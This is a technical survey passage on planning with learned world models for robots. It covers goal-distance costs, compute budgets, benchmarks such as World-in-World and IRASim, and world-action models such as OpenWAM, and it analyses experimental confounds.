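The simplest score is the distance between the predicted scene and a goal image, measured in the encoder's representation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model for a robot arm that predicts these representations, and its planner sums the absolute differences between the predicted features and those of the goal image. This score needs no labels or rewards, and any photograph of the finished task can serve as the goal. But the score is only approximate. In one test, the correct movement was 0.1 along one axis, but the predicted distance was smallest at about 0.05. An arm that replans after every movement can correct such an error on its next move.

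A more serious problem is that similarity to the goal picture doesn't measure how many steps remain. Two points on either side of a maze wall look almost the same from above, but the route between them may be long. Wang, Bounou and colleagues also built a maze in which touching the right-hand wall moves the agent instantly to the left side, so two very different pictures are only a moment apart. In manipulation, a gripper may have to move away from an object to get into position to grasp it. A planner that only tries to reduce the distance to the goal picture would reject that movement unless its horizon were long enough to include the benefit.

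Alrasheed and colleagues tested whether better predictions would solve this. They replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, and scored candidates by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets. With five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 92 per cent of episodes when the target was five steps ahead and 41 per cent when it was twenty. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40 per cent at twenty steps, so prediction error explains almost none of the failure at that distance. The distance to the target fell almost steadily along expert demonstrations, which suggests that detours were not the main problem either. But after five steps towards a target twenty steps away, good and bad candidates are about equally far from it, so the score hardly distinguishes them.

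The planner can simulate more steps ahead or aim for a nearer subgoal. In the same study, planning with the learned model reached the goal image in 30 per cent of episodes with five-step rollouts. Thirty-step rollouts raised this to 47 per cent with the same amount of computing, and subgoal images five steps ahead raised it to 76 per cent. However, those subgoals came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a robot would not have for a new task.

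Researchers can also change the representation so that distance corresponds better to steps. Wang, Bounou and colleagues take the change between successive codes, v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t, and add the penalty

1 − cos(v_t, v_{t+1})

to the training error. The penalty is zero when successive changes point in the same direction. If they are also of similar size, the distance between two frames is roughly proportional to the number of steps between them. In the mazes, distances in the new representation closely followed the shortest route, although the training recordings wandered. Straightness is not enough by itself. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026), the model with the straightest paths on a cube task had lower planning success than other models.

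The number of steps between two states can also depend on the direction of travel, which an ordinary distance cannot represent. A single push can knock a cup off a table, but putting it back takes many movements. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) trains a network to estimate the time to a goal, using pairs of frames that are either five actions apart in the same episode or drawn at random from the recordings. In general, such training keeps the distance from each frame to the next within one step and makes the distance between random pairs as large as that limit allows. The distance from one frame to a remote one then approaches the length of the shortest chain of recorded steps between them.

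Such an estimate is a learned value, a prediction of how much time or reward remains from a given state. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) proposes it as the planning cost because plain distance can have many local minima, where every small change to the plan makes the score worse although a much better plan exists. A value can also estimate the time or reward remaining beyond the planning horizon, so a five-step rollout needn't reach the goal. But the value depends on the recordings it was learned from. If the demonstrators took forty steps to do something that needs five, a value that predicts the usual remaining time will score good positions poorly. In states the recordings don't cover, the value may be badly wrong, and the planner can't detect this from the score.

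A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, can judge a predicted outcome against a written instruction, so no goal image is needed. *EmbodiedSkills* describes an earlier system, FOREWARN, that adapts such a model to assess predicted futures. This kind of model is better at judging whether a cup is on the shelf than whether the robot's fingers are two millimetres too far apart. It can also give a high score to a future that only looks right. Scoring thousands of candidates with a large model would take too long, so this method suits ranking a few proposals.

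The planner also has to apply the score at suitable points in the plan. With three moves, (2, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 3) both take the block to 6 and get a perfect score if only the end counts. An agent that picks (0, 3, 3) carries out the 0 and then plans three new moves. If it keeps picking (0, 3, 3), the block never moves. Adding up the squared error after every move favors (2, 2, 2), which totals 16 + 4 + 0 = 20, over (0, 3, 3), which totals 36 + 9 + 0 = 45. Vesessook and Yang found in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* that scoring only the end of the horizon can make a usable model look bad when the agent carries out only the first part of each plan. Scoring the end of that first part repaired performance on two tasks, and scoring every step helped substantially on others.

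### What planning costs and when to skip it

The time for one CEM plan is roughly

candidates × rounds × horizon × time per prediction.

*V-JEPA 2* reports planning times for two models on the same graphics card, both planning one step ahead. Cosmos, a video generator fine-tuned on robot actions, took 4 minutes to choose an action. It tested 80 candidates in each of 10 rounds, making 800 predictions at about 0.3 seconds each. The V-JEPA 2 model, which predicts compact representations, took 16 seconds to choose an action using 8,000 predictions, or about 0.002 seconds each. A pick-and-place task took 18 actions, so planning it would take about 72 minutes with Cosmos and about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2.

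Longer horizons quickly become impractical for a slow model. *LeWAM* (2026) uses 300 candidates and 30 rounds for its CEM comparison. With a horizon of five, such a search makes 45,000 predictions per plan, which would take Cosmos almost four hours at 0.3 seconds each. The computation needed to roll out one candidate grows in proportion to the horizon, but the number of possible sequences grows exponentially, so a fixed number of candidates covers a smaller and smaller fraction of them. An agent with ten options at each step, for example, has 100,000 possible five-step sequences.

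The planner can reduce computation by starting each search from the previous plan. After the block's first move, it can drop that move from (2.5, 1.5, 2), add a 0 at the end and search around (1.5, 2, 0). *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* starts its searches this way and uses only 96 candidates and 3 rounds. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) takes its starting sequence from an existing policy instead.

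Planners can also make fewer predictions per candidate. Many repeat each planned action for several steps, so a plan of five actions can cover 25 steps of the environment. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) predicts the final states of many complete plans at once, without predicting the states in between. *WA-JEPA* (2026) refines one proposal in four stages instead of using a population of candidates. On three simulated tasks, it used 1.9 to 5.6 per cent as much arithmetic as a CEM planner and took about 32 milliseconds per plan.

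An agent saves the most computation by not planning when there is little to gain. *Imagining Before Acting* (Pan, 2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, describes a robot that has a fixed policy learned from demonstrations and can rank the policy's proposals with a world model. At each step, a separate predictor estimates the world model's error from activity inside its network, and the robot does full planning only when the estimated error is high. It did as well as a version that always planned, with about half as much planning and, in the best case, half the computation.

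When a world model's estimated error is high, the agent has good reason to check its plan before continuing, but also reason to doubt any new plan based on the same model's predictions. AgiBot's *tau0 wm* instead first checks how well each proposed action agrees with the actions its policy has learned, and simulates futures only if no proposal scores well. This avoids relying on the world model's estimate of its own error, but an action can be typical of the policy and still fail in the current situation.

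Skipping planning is safe only if the trigger detects the cases that need it. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a driving model whose rollouts gradually lost obstacles. The planner used disagreement among several learned models as a warning sign, but this scored only 0.52 at separating cases with an obstacle from cases without one, where guessing gives 0.50. If the obstacle disappears from every model's predictions, the models can all predict a clear road with little disagreement.

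## Whether planning with predicted futures improves behaviour

A planner can always find the candidate with the best predicted result, but the agent benefits only if that candidate works out better in the real environment than what it would have done anyway. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, a September 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, treats this benefit as the highest of three levels a world model can reach. A plausible model keeps objects, geometry and motion consistent over a rollout. A controllable model also predicts how they change when the action changes, and an actionable model improves a decision.

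The test for an actionable model has two conditions. Let D be the system that makes the decision, such as a planner, and let ∅ stand for having no world model. With p_θ as the world model and U as the measured benefit, for example task success, the conditions are

D(h_t, p_θ) ≠ D(h_t, ∅) and E[U(D(h_t, p_θ))] > E[U(D(h_t, ∅))].

Predicted futures improve behaviour only if they change what the agent does and those changes improve its results on average. The predictions must also arrive before the robot has to act. To test whether they help, an agent that uses predictions should be compared with one that doesn't, with the same controller and computing budget for both. Otherwise, the agent with a world model usually also considers more options and calls its scorer more often, which might have helped without any predictions. Extra cameras and access to a simulator's hidden state also count as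 part of the method.

An experiment can show that planning with predicted futures improves behaviour without testing how accurate the predictions are. A model that predicts much of the future incorrectly may still help a planner if it ranks the available actions correctly.

### Four tasks with and without a world model

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, compared video generators and other world models by how well an agent performed with their help. An expanded version, *World-In-World* (2026), added models and experiments. The benchmark is a closed-loop evaluation, since the agent's choices change what it observes next, and all four tasks run in simulators:

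- In active recognition, the agent has to name a marked object that is partly hidden or visible only from an extreme angle. It can move to get a better view and has ten decisions. There are 551 episodes.
- In image-goal navigation, the agent has to come within half a metre of the spot where a photograph was taken, using at most 20 decisions. There are 144 episodes.
- In embodied question answering, the agent explores a building and answers a question, such as how many cushions are on the red sofa. A language model grades the answers to 184 questions on a scale that runs from 0 to 100.
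- In manipulation, a robot arm presses buttons, slides a block to a coloured target, fits a piece onto a peg or stacks cups. There are 50 episodes of each.

World models accept different inputs, so the benchmark uses a common action interface to translate each plan into the form a model accepts. Text-to-video generators receive a description of the movements, and models trained on actions receive the actions themselves. Models that take camera positions receive a path in which each forward step is 0.2 metres and each turn is 22.5 degrees.

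The planning loop is the same for every model. A proposal policy, usually the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, suggests two to five plans. The world model generates a video for each plan, and the vision-language model scores the videos. In navigation, for example, the agent compares three plans of five moves each, carries out the first three moves of the best plan, and plans again. In recognition and question answering, the vision-language model also uses the generated views to produce its answer.

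Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several of the generators on about 40,000 clips with recorded actions. The clips for the three indoor exploration tasks came from scenes that were not in the tests. All agents in the table use Qwen2.5-VL-72B to propose plans. The figures are success rates in per cent, except for the answer scores. "Trained" marks the models fine-tuned on actions, and dashes mark combinations without a reported result.

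| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Answer score | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 45.7 | 44.5 |
| Navigation World Models | 57.4 | 40.3 | 47.1 | – |
| SVD | 57.7 | 40.3 | 46.9 | 44.0 |
| SVD, trained | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 55.4 | 36.8 | 46.6 | 44.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2, trained | 60.3 | 41.7 | 46.5 | 45.0 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
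| Wan2.1, trained | 62.6 | 45.1 | 48.2 | – |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion | 59.5 | 43.1 | 47.2 | – |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion, trained | 62.4 | 46.5 | 48.4 | – |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.8 | – | – | – |

Every world model improved recognition and navigation. The best one raised the number of successful navigation episodes from 51 to 67 out of 144. Scores for answering questions rose by three points at most. In manipulation, generators without action training did not help, and the best trained model gained four successes in 200 episodes, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it is much easier to predict how a view shifts when the camera turns than how a block moves when a gripper touches it. The AnyGoal experiments showed the same difference between free movement and contact.

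Recognition success correlated only loosely with automatic scores of the generated video's image quality. It correlated more closely with a score that Zhang and colleagues call controllability, which they compute from the perceptual similarity between the predicted view and the true one. This score measures overall accuracy, because a model loses points for showing the wrong wallpaper as well as for turning the wrong way.

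Training on recorded actions usually helped, and adding more examples helped further. Recognition success with Wan2.1 rose from 60.3 to 63.3 per cent when the number of training examples rose from 400 to 80,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training helps an agent more than switching to a better pretrained generator. Their results only partly support this. After training, Wan2.1 matched the newer Wan2.2 on recognition. But Runway Gen4 scored highest of all without action training, and the untrained Wan2.2 matched the trained SVD on navigation. A smaller version of Wan2.2, with 5 billion parameters, gained one point on recognition from training and nothing on navigation.

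More computation at decision time also improved results. When agents generated about 11 predictions per episode instead of three, their recognition success rose from 53.4 to 61.0 per cent with the trained SVD, and from 56.6 to 62.6 per cent with the trained Wan2.1. However, the benchmark has no agent that uses the same amount of computation without generating video, so it doesn't meet the equal-budget condition.

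### What else changed along with the predictions

The benchmark lists an image as the untrained SVD's only control input, so the model's predictions apparently could not depend on the plan under consideration. Yet using it raised recognition from 50.3 to 57.7 per cent and the number of navigation goals reached from 51 to 58. Navigation World Models, a video model built to predict the view along a given path, also reached 58. The gains with SVD are hard to explain if agents benefit by comparing the consequences of their actions.

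The seven extra goals may be chance, but the recognition gain of about 40 episodes probably isn't. Other changes to the agent could explain that gain. The agent with a world model compares two four-step plans, while the agent without one picks a single action at a time. The generated frames also give the vision-language model more pictures of the object to use when naming it. A plausible view from slightly further along might help the model name the object whether or not the view matches the planned movement.

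Two of the benchmark's largest gains are also hard to attribute to the world model alone. A rule-based agent that chooses its moves nearly at random reached 3 of the 144 navigation goals by itself and 33 with the trained Wan2.1. By default, however, the version with a world model also uses a vision-language model to judge its options, which the agent by itself lacks. On three of the manipulation tasks, a diffusion policy succeeded in 24.0 per cent of episodes by itself and 44.7 per cent with the trained SVD. Zhang and colleagues had removed this policy's text input to make its proposals more varied, so by itself it had no information about which coloured target the instruction named. The scorer that chose among its proposals did have the goal.

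In the benchmark's one clean comparison of scorers, Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language model's judgement in navigation with a simple rule that selects the plan whose predicted view is perceptually closest to the goal photograph. With the same SVD model, successes rose from 62 to 69, and with Wan2.1 from 65 to 70. The paths also became much more direct. Changing the scorer therefore helped about as much as action training, which had added four successes for SVD and ten for Wan2.1.

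How much a world model helps also depends on how well the agent does without one. With InternVL3 in place of Qwen, the agent reached only 19 navigation goals alone but 59 with the trained SVD, close to Qwen's 62. On question answering, where InternVL3 was already slightly better than Qwen, the same world model made no difference.

### Planning towards a goal picture on real robots

In 2016, Finn and Levine's robots chose how to push objects by predicting video of the results. Later systems planned by predicting compact features instead of video. One of these, DINO-WM, as Wang and colleagues describe it, predicts how the features of a pretrained image encoder will change and searches for actions that lead to the goal's features. Nam and colleagues' tests compared DINO-WM with other world models but didn't measure how much an agent gains by planning.

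*V-JEPA 2* reports a test on two real robot arms in different laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. The planner received pictures of the goal and no further training for either laboratory. For pick-and-place, it received a series of goal pictures and moved to the next one after reaching the current one.

| Task | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 10 | 10 |
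| Grasp a cup | 7 | 6 |
| Grasp a box | 3 | 2 |
| Move while holding a cup | 9 | 6 |
| Move while holding a box | 8 | 7 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 8 | 8 |
| Pick up and place a box | 8 | 5 |

With only ten trials, eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. The robots did better at picking up and placing a box (13 of 20) than at grasping one (5 of 20), although the first task includes grasping. The tasks may have differed in difficulty because the objects' locations and the arm's starting pose varied between trials, or the intermediate pictures may have helped.

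The ladder's standard is awkward to apply to this kind of planner, which has no policy to fall back on. Without the world model, the planner only samples random movements, and that is easy to beat. A more informative comparison would be with a policy trained on the same robot recordings and given the same goal pictures and the same time to choose each action.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues, in *IRASim*, included both kinds of baseline. IRASim is a video model that receives a separate action for each frame. A real robot had to close a drawer or put a mandarin on one of two plates. The planner sampled 50 straight movements around the gripper, predicted a video for each and chose the one that ended closest to a goal picture. The robot succeeded in 7 to 20 per cent of trials when movements were chosen at random, and in 80 to 87 per cent when the planner measured closeness by the average squared difference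 between pixels. All the rates are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 trials per task.

This comparison holds the set of candidates fixed, so better proposals cannot explain the difference. Success also depends on the scorer. When Zhu and colleagues kept the same video model but compared features from a standard image classifier instead of pixels, success fell to between 60 and 73 per cent.

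Zhu and colleagues tested IRASim in a simulated version of Push-T, where the baseline was a competent diffusion policy trained on 200 expert demonstrations. At each decision, the policy proposed several trajectories, IRASim predicted a video for each, and a second network estimated from the last frame how far the block would overlap the target. The average actual overlap over 100 trials, where 1 is a perfect fit, rose from 0.637 with the policy alone to 0.961 with 50 proposals.

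The improvement required additional data. Before planning, Zhu and colleagues ran the trained policy in the simulator, recorded its successes and failures, and trained IRASim on these recordings along with the demonstrations. The table shows how the score depended on the number of these recordings.

| Extra recordings | 5 proposals | 10 proposals | 50 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.679 | 0.572 | 0.418 |
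| 100 | 0.847 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| 200 | 0.866 | 0.916 | 0.912 |
| 500 | 0.907 | 0.906 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.886 | 0.945 | 0.961 |

Without extra recordings, choosing among five proposals helped slightly, but considering more made the agent perform worse, and with 50 it did far worse than the policy alone. The model was trained only on expert pushes, so it had little basis for predicting how a push fails. The more proposals the planner considered, the more likely it was to find one that the model wrongly predicted would succeed.

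The top row also shows that extra samples don't improve performance by themselves. Picking one of 50 proposed trajectories at random does as well on average as proposing only one, so any gain has to come from ranking them. Without extra recordings, the ranking of 10 or 50 proposals was worse than chance. The rise from 0.418 to 0.961 in the last column is therefore good evidence that the quality of the predictions matters. A rival method, generative predictive control, also supports this. It used a different world model to rank 50 proposals from an equally skilled policy and improved only from 0.642 to 0.698, though it may have had different training data.

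Prediction may not have been the best use of the extra recordings. The video model learned from up to 1,000 of them, and the network that estimates overlap learned from recordings of the same kind, but the policy learned from none. If Zhu and colleagues had also trained the policy on the successful recordings, its score without planning might have risen well above 0.637. The published comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of looking ahead from the benefit of having up to six times as many recordings.

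### Agents that decide when to look ahead

In all of these systems, a fixed program determines when to call the world model and how to use the result. A language-model agent could instead call the world model as a tool when it needs a prediction. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested whether agents do this well.

Nine vision-language models acted as agents in four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, the agent could act in the environment or try an action in the world model first. The world model was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each vision-language model used the world model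 at least once, and its average percentage success rate with and without access to the world model.

| Agent | Episodes with a call | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 100 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 | 20 | 20 |
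| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |

Six of the nine agents did worse with access to a perfect simulator than without it. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator in nearly every episode, and its performance fell the most. GPT-5 improved from 77 to 89 per cent on the frozen lake and from 6 to 14 per cent on Sokoban, but did slightly worse on navigation. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate each action before taking it, average success fell on all four tasks, by more than when simulation was optional.

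The agents also answered questions about images, and could call the video generator Wan2.1 to produce imagined views. GPT-5 never called it. The two Llama models called it for about 37 per cent of questions, and every other model for less than 10 per cent. Average accuracy changed by at most one percentage point.

Qian and colleagues estimated that agents misused about 15 per cent of predictions. In the interactive tasks, agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. With images, they tended to ask for vague scenes and then misread the ambiguous results. Many used the tool to confirm an existing guess. If the guess was wrong, the generator produced a plausible picture of the wrong thing, and the agent became more confident. The researchers sorted cases into these categories with help from GPT-4o, so the proportions are rough.

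Episodes with more calls succeeded less often, but this may be because agents simulate more when an episode is already going badly. Comparing agents with and without access to the tool avoids that problem but has others. In the published algorithm, simulated actions count towards the episode's step limit, just as real ones do. If the experiments followed this algorithm, some agents may have failed because they ran out of steps. The tool's instructions may also have distracted the agents. GPT-4o's overall success rate fell by four percentage points with access, although it called the tool in only 18 per cent of episodes. For the calls alone to explain that drop, they would have had to lower the success rate in those episodes by about 22 points.

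The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the study shows that a more accurate world model would not have helped these agents with the interactive tasks, since theirs was already exact. A search program using the same world model could have tried sequences of moves until one reached the goal.

*Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, October 2026) cited this result and placed the tool in a more structured framework, PreAct-Nav. A navigation policy proposes a movement along a city street, and a vision-language model reviews it. If the reviewer cannot decide from the current view, and a preview might settle the question, it calls the Predictive Sandbox, which runs the action-conditioned model Cosmos3-Nano and returns a short video of the proposed movement. The reviewer then accepts or revises the movement.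 If it accepts no proposal within a fixed budget, the agent carries out the policy's original one. Afterwards, the reviewer compares the real view with what it expected and updates a written subgoal, such as reaching the middle of the block.

On 4,634 routes that the policy had not trained on, the full framework raised the success rate from 77.8 to 83.4 per cent with Qwen3.8-27B as the reviewer, and to 84.2 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best result came from a stronger policy, OmniVLA, whose success rate rose from 82.7 to 86.2 per cent with Qwen as the reviewer.

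Xie and colleagues also tested the framework with some parts turned off. The success rate was 78.3 per cent with review alone, 81.5 with previews added, 82.4 with memory of past events and subgoals added instead, and 83.4 with both. Previews raised success by 3.2 percentage points without memory but only 1.0 with it, so previews and memory evidently fix many of the same mistakes.

The remaining percentage point is a net gain of about 47 routes. With previews, the agent succeeded on nearly 7 per cent of the routes it had failed with memory alone, and failed on 0.2 per cent of those it had completed. So misleading previews did little harm here, in contrast to what Qian and colleagues found. The gain was 3.7 percentage points on routes longer than 20 metres, where looking ahead ought to matter more, and 0.3 on shorter ones.

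All of these tests ran on recorded street images. After each movement, the program found the nearest recorded position and showed the agent the picture taken there. If the movement ended more than a metre from any recorded position, the agent failed, so it could fail for taking a good route that the person with the camera had not walked. Pedestrians also never reacted to the agent. Xie and colleagues add one demonstration on a real robot, which illustrates the method but can't establish a success rate.

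### Separating the predictions from everything else

When an agent improves after its designers add a world model, the cause might be the predictions, the larger set of options, the scorer, the extra training data or the extra computation. An experimenter can separate most of these by fixing the set of candidate actions and changing only how the agent chooses among them:

- at random;
- with the scorer looking only at the current view;
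- with the scorer looking also at forecasts that the model made without being told the action;
- with the scorer looking at a forecast for each action;
- with the scorer looking at the true outcome of each action, taken from a simulator.

If success rises from the first condition to the second, the scorer is useful without predictions. A further rise in the third means that generated pictures help even when they cannot be used to tell the candidates apart. Only the change from the third condition to the fourth measures the value of action-conditioned prediction. The change from the fourth to the fifth shows what a perfect model would add, and any failures that remain in the fifth come from the candidates or the scorer.

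No study here ran the whole series, though several ran parts of it. IRASim's real-robot test compares the first condition with the fourth. World-in-World accidentally ran a rough version of the third with its untrained SVD, which raised recognition by 7.4 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the trained SVD. Xie and colleagues tested something close to the second by having a vision-language model choose between the policy's movement and some alternatives based on the current view, which raised success by only 0.9 points. Alrasheed and colleagues ran the fifth by replacing their learned model with the simulator itself, and the planner still failed on most distant goals.

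The other two explanations, extra data and extra computation, need their own controls. To control for data, the experimenter can train the policy on everything the world model learned from, or train a network to score proposed actions directly without generating a future. To control for computation, the experimenter can give the agent without a world model the same amount of time for further reasoning. Xie and colleagues tried this with a reviewer that had neither previews nor memory. Its success rate levelled off near 78.4 per cent as it used more computation, while the full framework reached about 83.3 per cent. Since most of that gap comes from memory, a more informative comparison would have been an agent with memory and extra time to reason, which they did not test.

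Success rates are also an imprecise way to judge a planner's choices, because an episode can succeed despite a bad decision. Wang and colleagues propose measuring regret under a fixed computing budget, which compares the action the planner chose with the best action given the real outcomes. Suppose an agent has to topple a cup, and a shove works 80 per cent of the time and a gentle push 50 per cent. A planner that picks the push has a regret of 0.30, even if the cup falls. Measuring regret requires knowing the outcomes of actions the agent did not take, so it is much easier in a simulator than on a real robot.

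## Models that produce the action and the future together

An agent that plans by search has to predict the result of every action it considers. The main alternative is a world-action model, which learns from robot recordings to generate both future observations and the actions that go with them. The robot carries out the generated actions without comparing them with others.

### Two ways to split one distribution

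Let A be the robot's actions over the next few steps and Y the observations that follow. A world-action model learns their joint distribution given the history h, which here includes the task instruction. The chain rule of probability splits this distribution in two ways:

P(Y, A | h) = P(A | h) P(Y | A, h)

P(Y, A | h) = P(Y | h) P(A | Y, h)

The joint distribution of actions and futures, P(A, Y | h), can be factored in two ways. In the first, a policy, P(A | h), proposes an action, and an action-conditioned world model, P(Y | A, h), predicts its consequence. In the second, a passive predictor, P(Y | h), generates a desired future from the instruction, and an inverse dynamics model, P(A | Y, h), infers the action from that future. Hou and colleagues therefore treat policies, world models and inverse dynamics models as different queries of this one distribution.

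Only P(Y | A, h) accepts a proposed action as input, so an engineer can use it to predict what would happen if another action replaced the policy's. The prediction can be read as the effect of an intervention only if the recordings cover that action and contain no confounding.

In the recordings described earlier, people push the cup gently in 18 per cent of cases and shove it in 2 per cent. When the video is generated before the action, an exact passive predictor shows the cup falling in 10.6 per cent of its videos. For those videos, the inverse model returns a gentle push with probability 0.85 and a shove with probability 0.15. For the videos in which the cup stays standing, it nearly always returns no contact. Over all the videos, the robot pushes gently 18 per cent of the time and shoves 2 per cent, as the people did.

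Bayes' rule still gives the effect of a shove from these numbers: P(fall | shove) = 0.106 × 0.151 / 0.02 = 0.80. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* proves that this conversion works for any action that occurs in the recordings, if the model has learned the joint distribution exactly. But a program would have to do this calculation for each action and compare the results, which a standard world-action model never does.

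Generating the future first may also produce one that no available action can bring about. In an exact model this can't happen, because P(Y | h) averages over the recorded actions and is zero if none of them leads to Y. Real generators are not exact, and they are trained mostly on videos of people and other machines, which can make movements that a given robot can't. If the goal is to fetch a cup from a high shelf, a generator might show the arm stretching or the cup jumping into the gripper. The inverse model will still return some action for that video, because it has no output to indicate that no action would work.

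### Training and running OpenWAM

World-action models usually differ in so many respects that comparing them reveals little about the effect of the order of generation. In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built one in which they could change the order and keep the rest fixed. They started from Wan2.2-5B, a 5-billion-parameter video generator, and trained it further on about 14,600 hours of video of robots and people handling objects, without action labels. This took 14 days on 32 GPUs. In the same stage, they made the generator causal, so that each short chunk of video depends only on the present and the past.

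They then added an "action expert", a network with 2 billion parameters that generates 16 actions for each chunk of video. The two networks have separate weights but share attention layers, so video and action features can influence each other. Both learn from demonstrations by flow matching. If Z is the recorded video or action sequence and ε is random noise, each network receives the mixture (1 − τ)ε + τZ, with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the direction Z − ε.

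An attention mask sets what each network can see, which gives four modes:

- Joint generation removes the noise from video and actions together, with each visible to the other.
- Video-then-action completes the video and then generates actions to match.
- Action-then-video completes the actions and then predicts their consequences.
- Decoupled generation produces both, but neither can see the other's future.

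In the two sequential modes, the second stage trains on recorded video or actions but receives generated ones at run time, so its training doesn't include the first stage's errors. In action-then-video mode, the model predicts the video after generating the actions, so the video can help the robot choose only if a planner generates several action sequences and compares their videos.

The order of generation made little difference to success. Across four sets of LIBERO tasks, the averages were 98.6 per cent for video-then-action, 98.0 for decoupled, 97.6 for joint and 96.8 for action-then-video. These scores are too close to 100 for the benchmark to separate the modes well, but actions generated without access to the predicted future did about as well as the rest. On three real-world tasks with a two-armed robot, including putting bread in a toaster, video-then-action reached 92.1 per cent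 and joint generation 91.9.

The starting video generator mattered far more. On LIBERO-Long, a set of longer tasks, video-then-action succeeded in 68.4 per cent of trials when it started from the original Wan2.2-5B and 97.8 per cent when it started from the adapted generator, with the same action architecture, demonstrations and later training. But the adapted generator had been both trained on robot video and made causal, and Yu and colleagues point out that the comparison measures the combined effect of these two changes.

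### Futures that a robot can carry out

An inverse dynamics model, like a policy that copies actions from successful futures, reflects the demonstrators' habits as well as the effects of actions. If two movements could produce the same video, the model is more likely to predict the one that people used more often. A network that also receives the instruction may learn to predict the task's usual actions and make little use of the video.

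Yu and colleagues tested this by training inverse models on LIBERO-Long, freezing them, and then adapting only the video predictor to four new tasks. A full-context inverse model received the instruction and earlier history, while a local-context one received only the current image, the robot's own position readings and the future video. Some of the training data came from restoring a saved simulator state and trying other actions. The paper calls these transitions counterfactual, though each results from an intervention. The table shows success rates in per cent.

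| Inverse model | Training data | LIBERO-Long | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Demonstrations | 97.8 | 44.5 |
| Full context | Both | 92.2 | 47.0 |
| Local context | Demonstrations | 25.8 | 21.5 |
| Local context | Other actions | 90.6 | 84.5 |
| Local context | Both | 94.4 | 84.0 |

The full-context model trained on demonstrations did well on two of the four new tasks and failed every trial of the other two. Hiding the instruction and history helped only when the training data included actions beyond the demonstrations. Adding those actions also improved a forward model. Among 16 possible outcomes from one starting state, the correct one was closest to the model's prediction 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent after training on demonstrations alone and 6.25 per cent for guessing.

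The video predictors in this test had trained on each new task. In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested video generators and an inverse model on LIBERO tasks that neither had trained on. They trained the inverse model on 9,637 hours of robot recordings, froze it, and used it to recover actions from videos of the tasks. Actions recovered from real recordings succeeded in 57.0 per cent of trials, compared with 72.3 per cent for replaying the recorded actions. With videos generated by Wan2.2 or Cosmos, success fell to 0.3 and 0.4 per cent. Even with 50 attempts at each task, the better generator reached only 5.9 per cent.

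Because the inverse model was the same throughout, the collapse must have come from the generated videos. Zhao and colleagues found grippers that looked flat, fingers in physically implausible positions and objects that did not match the starting image. The generators had used much of their capacity on the background.

The remedy was to retrain the generators with an extra penalty, the VITA loss. During training, the frozen inverse model recovers an action from each generated frame, and the penalty grows as that action departs from the recorded action and from the action recovered from the real frame. A visual error is therefore penalised more if it would change what the robot does. Success rose to 47.0 per cent with Wan2.2 and 51.7 per cent with Cosmos. Because the inverse model was frozen, the improvement came entirely from better generated futures.

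A generator trained this way might learn to produce images from which only this inverse model can infer the correct actions. However, the penalty also helped world-action models that produce their own actions and don't use the inverse model at run time. One of them, LingBot-VA, improved from 35.1 to 47.2 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, a version of the benchmark with altered cameras, lighting and layouts.

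In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve predictions of the future by training on better video data. They first trained a generator on clips of complete events, such as picking up an object, with captions that name the hand, the object and the motion. They then trained it on fixed-length chunks and compressed its many generation steps into one, which takes about 0.12 seconds. They then added an action expert that reads the generator's internal features. Before the compression, an automatic judge rated 90 per cent of the generator's robot videos as following their instructions, compared with 42 per cent for a version trained on fixed-length chunks instead of complete events.

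On a real two-armed robot, Video Prediction Policy 2 succeeded in 58.5 per cent of trials without training on the specific tasks, compared with 40.0 per cent for the vision-language-action policy π0.5. In LIBERO-Pro tests that moved the objects or changed the task, they scored 45.0 and 11.0 per cent respectively, although both exceed 96 per cent on standard LIBERO. On RoboDojo, a harder simulated benchmark, Video Prediction Policy 2 led with 32.3 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 22.5 per cent, and a model from *OpenWAM* (2026), an unrelated project with the same name as Yu and colleagues' framework, scored 11.9 per cent. These results compare whole systems with different training data, so they don't isolate the value of predicting the future at run time.

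### Whether the future must be generated at run time

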